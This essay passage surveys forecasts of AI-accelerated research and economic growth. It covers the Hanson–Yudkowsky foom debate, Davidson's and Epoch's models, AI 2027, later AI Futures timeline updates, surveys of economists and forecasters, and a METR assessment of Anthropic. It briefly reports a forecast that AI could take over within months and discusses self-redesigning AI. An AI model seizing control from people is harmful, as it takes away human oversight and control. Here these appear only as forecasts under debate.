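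AI research could also accelerate for some time before GDP did. National accounts generally value a company's own research by what it costs. If a company spends the same $10 billion on research as before but makes twice as much progress, the research still counts as $10 billion. The extra progress adds to GDP only when customers buy better products or use them to produce more. Soto and colleagues add that official data often omit part of what firms invest in intangible assets to make use of a new technology.

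Weak productivity growth is therefore good evidence against an economic explosion today, but poor evidence about the pace of research inside AI companies. The public records of algorithmic progress would be more informative about that research, especially Stockfish's, because an outside tester measures its progress on the same hardware. A lasting acceleration in several of these records would suggest that AI can speed up the search for better algorithms even where people have searched for years.

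## How economists and AI forecasters judge the odds

Economists and AI forecasters can draw very different conclusions about growth from the same evidence. Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts and found that those of the two groups barely overlap. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all economists expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth, while people in the AI industry expect far more, in some cases 30 points.

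### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The disagreement predates modern AI. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who had divided history into periods of steady growth, argued online with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

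Hanson reasoned from past growth. Farming and industry each made growth much faster, and the gains spread across whole economies because people copied, sold and built on one another's inventions. Hanson expected machine intelligence to spread in the same way. An economist at Econlib who conditionally agreed described it as arriving gradually and in a decentralised way, with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first.

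Yudkowsky reasoned from how minds improve. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself might break the historical pattern, and that a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world as a result.

How fast AI improves and how widely the improvement spreads are separate questions, since several companies could go through a rapid intelligence explosion together. The evidence on spread is mixed so far. Several companies compete at the frontier, as Hanson expected, but the feedback METR reported at Anthropic relies on models that outsiders don't have.

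### Davidson's models and GATE

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used models to examine whether advanced AI could make world output grow by more than 30 percent a year, and concluded that this was plausible within the century. In a 2023 report, he modeled how long the transition to such AI would take.

The later model builds on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed to train an AI comparable to the human brain and gave a median date of 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson added feedback from AI research. His model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as "effective compute" rises. Effective compute combines the computing used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms.

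The main inputs to Davidson's model are the effective compute needed to automate every task and the gap between that level and the one needed to automate 20 percent of tasks. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing the gap takes four years. If AI's own research raises the average growth to a hundredfold a year, it takes two. Davidson's central estimate for the transition from 20 percent to full automation was about three years.

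It is too early to tell whether that estimate is right. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, but Davidson's 20 percent refers to cognitive work across the economy, where firms use AI much less.

GATE, Epoch AI's model, treats automation similarly and adds an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips. Growth pays for more computing, which automates more work. Users can set the inputs in an online version, so GATE is better suited to comparing assumptions than to producing a single checkable, dated forecast.

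### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story supported by forecasting models. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027, research speeds up, and superintelligence follows within the year. The models' main inputs are the trend in METR's time horizon, the growth in computing power, and estimates of how much each new kind of AI would speed up research.

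The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than most of its team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the contributors, explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year. The contributor suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

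In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

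The scenario did much worse on its central mechanism, uplift from AI, than its overall grade suggested. Second Thoughts pointed out that the team's own estimate of this uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had kept the average up. But the AI Futures Project calculates that, if METR's November assessment is right, the acceleration due to AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

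### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

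The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate when this would happen. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the result depends too much on one of the model's 33 parameters, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight parameters. Forecasts also depend heavily on the supply of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that, under OpenAI's own computing projections, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

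In August 2026 the team added a method based on uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If U is today's coding uplift, D is the doubling time in months, and a company reaches the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, then

months remaining = D · log₂[(20 − 1)/(U − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated U at 2 and D at 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. A U of 1.3 would move the date to early 2029, and a U of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move it only to spring 2030. The forecast therefore depends less on how useful AI is today than on whether the gain keeps doubling.

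In the full forecasts, which also drew on time horizons and revenue, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. All three forecasters assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

### What surveys find

Surveys reach more people than the small teams that build models, but the wording of each question matters a great deal.

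| Event | Who estimated | Median or stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 80 AI experts, 2022 | 25% |
| The same event | 89 superforecasters, 2022 | 5%, then 2.5% after debate |
| Growth of effective compute triples for two years before 2029 | 8 AI forecasting experts, 2025 | 20% |
| The same event | 10 superforecasters, 2025 | 8% |
| AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% |

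METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. It asked them whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two.

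METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5 percent. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from doubt that AI will get that far. Both groups thought even such an AI would probably not triple the pace before 2029. However, the experts considered a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

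The sample was tiny, and METR presents the results as only suggestive. Clark's estimate is the view of one person at an AI company. AI might also be able to build its own successor without tripling the pace of progress.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, which asked economists and other groups about growth itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in the study, reports that 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary Americans answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American growth of about 2.5 percent a year, as did the median respondent in every other group.

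On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14 percent for the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) calculates that growth at that rate would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than growth at 2.5 percent.

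These answers explain why news about AI capabilities has so little effect on economists' growth forecasts. Becoming certain of the rapid scenario would raise an economist's forecast by about one percentage point at the median. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive.

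Later surveys don't show economists expecting an explosion either. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes an October *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, 54 percent of whom expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years, but "significantly" could mean half a percentage point or ten. In July, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a statement calling for urgent work to understand AI's effects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). The close agreement on 2.5 percent is therefore a poor guide to how confident economists are.

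### Whose forecasts have come true

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that those leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

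The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had also expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September.

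Revenue, which is harder to inflate than a test score, also beat expectations. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together bring in $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

These misses are correlated. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have missed on many benchmarks at once. It is also easy to pick examples that favour one side, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades everything in a single document to reduce this problem. Some forecasts were too high, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters expected 88 percent by the end of 2025 and the best score was 81.

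Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The record so far is a reason to trust AI forecasters more on capabilities, but not on growth.

### Forecasts that changed in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, led several forecasters to revise their dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had previously given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

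The team also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In January, Lifland's median date for that milestone was 2035.

METR guessed that AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in pace. If that is right, and the share is taken in logarithms, the speed-up from AI is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. The team then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

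| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in AI's share of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

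The methods give similar dates, but they rely heavily on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last method keeps only runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability, so its result depends on unusual input values. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the low end of what METR found plausible, AI's part is about 1.23, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

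Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

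Karthik Tadepalli, whose own model produced an explosion in 49 percent of simulations, at first largely accepted METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause of the speedup, but it did not rule out an increase in computing for experiments. If computing for experiments rose to twice its trend, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, so AI labour would account for less of the speedup.

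Tadepalli also doubts the high estimates of uplift. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3. This figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total uplift must be higher, but it still casts serious doubt on a tenfold estimate.

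Near-term economic forecasts look ordinary by comparison. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expected continued growth. They most often placed the next recession in 2029 or later, and thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause.

### Facts, definitions and starting points

Some of these disagreements are about measurable facts. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to lead quickly to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. That requires high returns to research, weak computing bottlenecks, and progress that carries over to work outside AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment has no evidence about the last of these conditions. A shortage of data on other kinds of work could leave AI very good at improving AI but much less useful elsewhere.

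Economists also have doubts about adoption and demand. Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for growth to exceed 10 percent, including rapid automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on what machines produce. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. But the conditions are probably linked, since an AI that could greatly speed up research would also make fast automation more likely.

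Other disagreements disappear once people define their terms. A forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive is little help in predicting when GDP will accelerate, and a median date conditional on no slowdown doesn't predict what governments and companies will allow. Even within METR's pilot, the experts generally took a tripling of effective compute to mean that AI had become as capable as people in all areas, while superforecasters were split. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Asking them to assume a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

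More discussion hasn't settled the disagreement either. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposing views spend 20 to 80 hours studying one another's arguments, but their forecasts didn't converge. The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu had a similar argument in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. The magazine *Asterisk* suggests that such arguments are too weak to overcome different starting beliefs.

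Suppose a sceptic starts with a 5 percent probability of explosive growth and an optimist with 50 percent. Evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 10 percent and the optimist's to 67 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them would have grown from 45 to about 57 percentage points. Evidence 20 times as likely would raise their estimates to 51 and 95 percent, but nothing observed so far is nearly that decisive about growth.

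Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033, which gives both sides an agreed test. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against such growth, which would be fair if the chance of it were 20 percent. Moll could still win if AI replaced every AI researcher in 2027 but the rest of the economy took more than six years to catch up.
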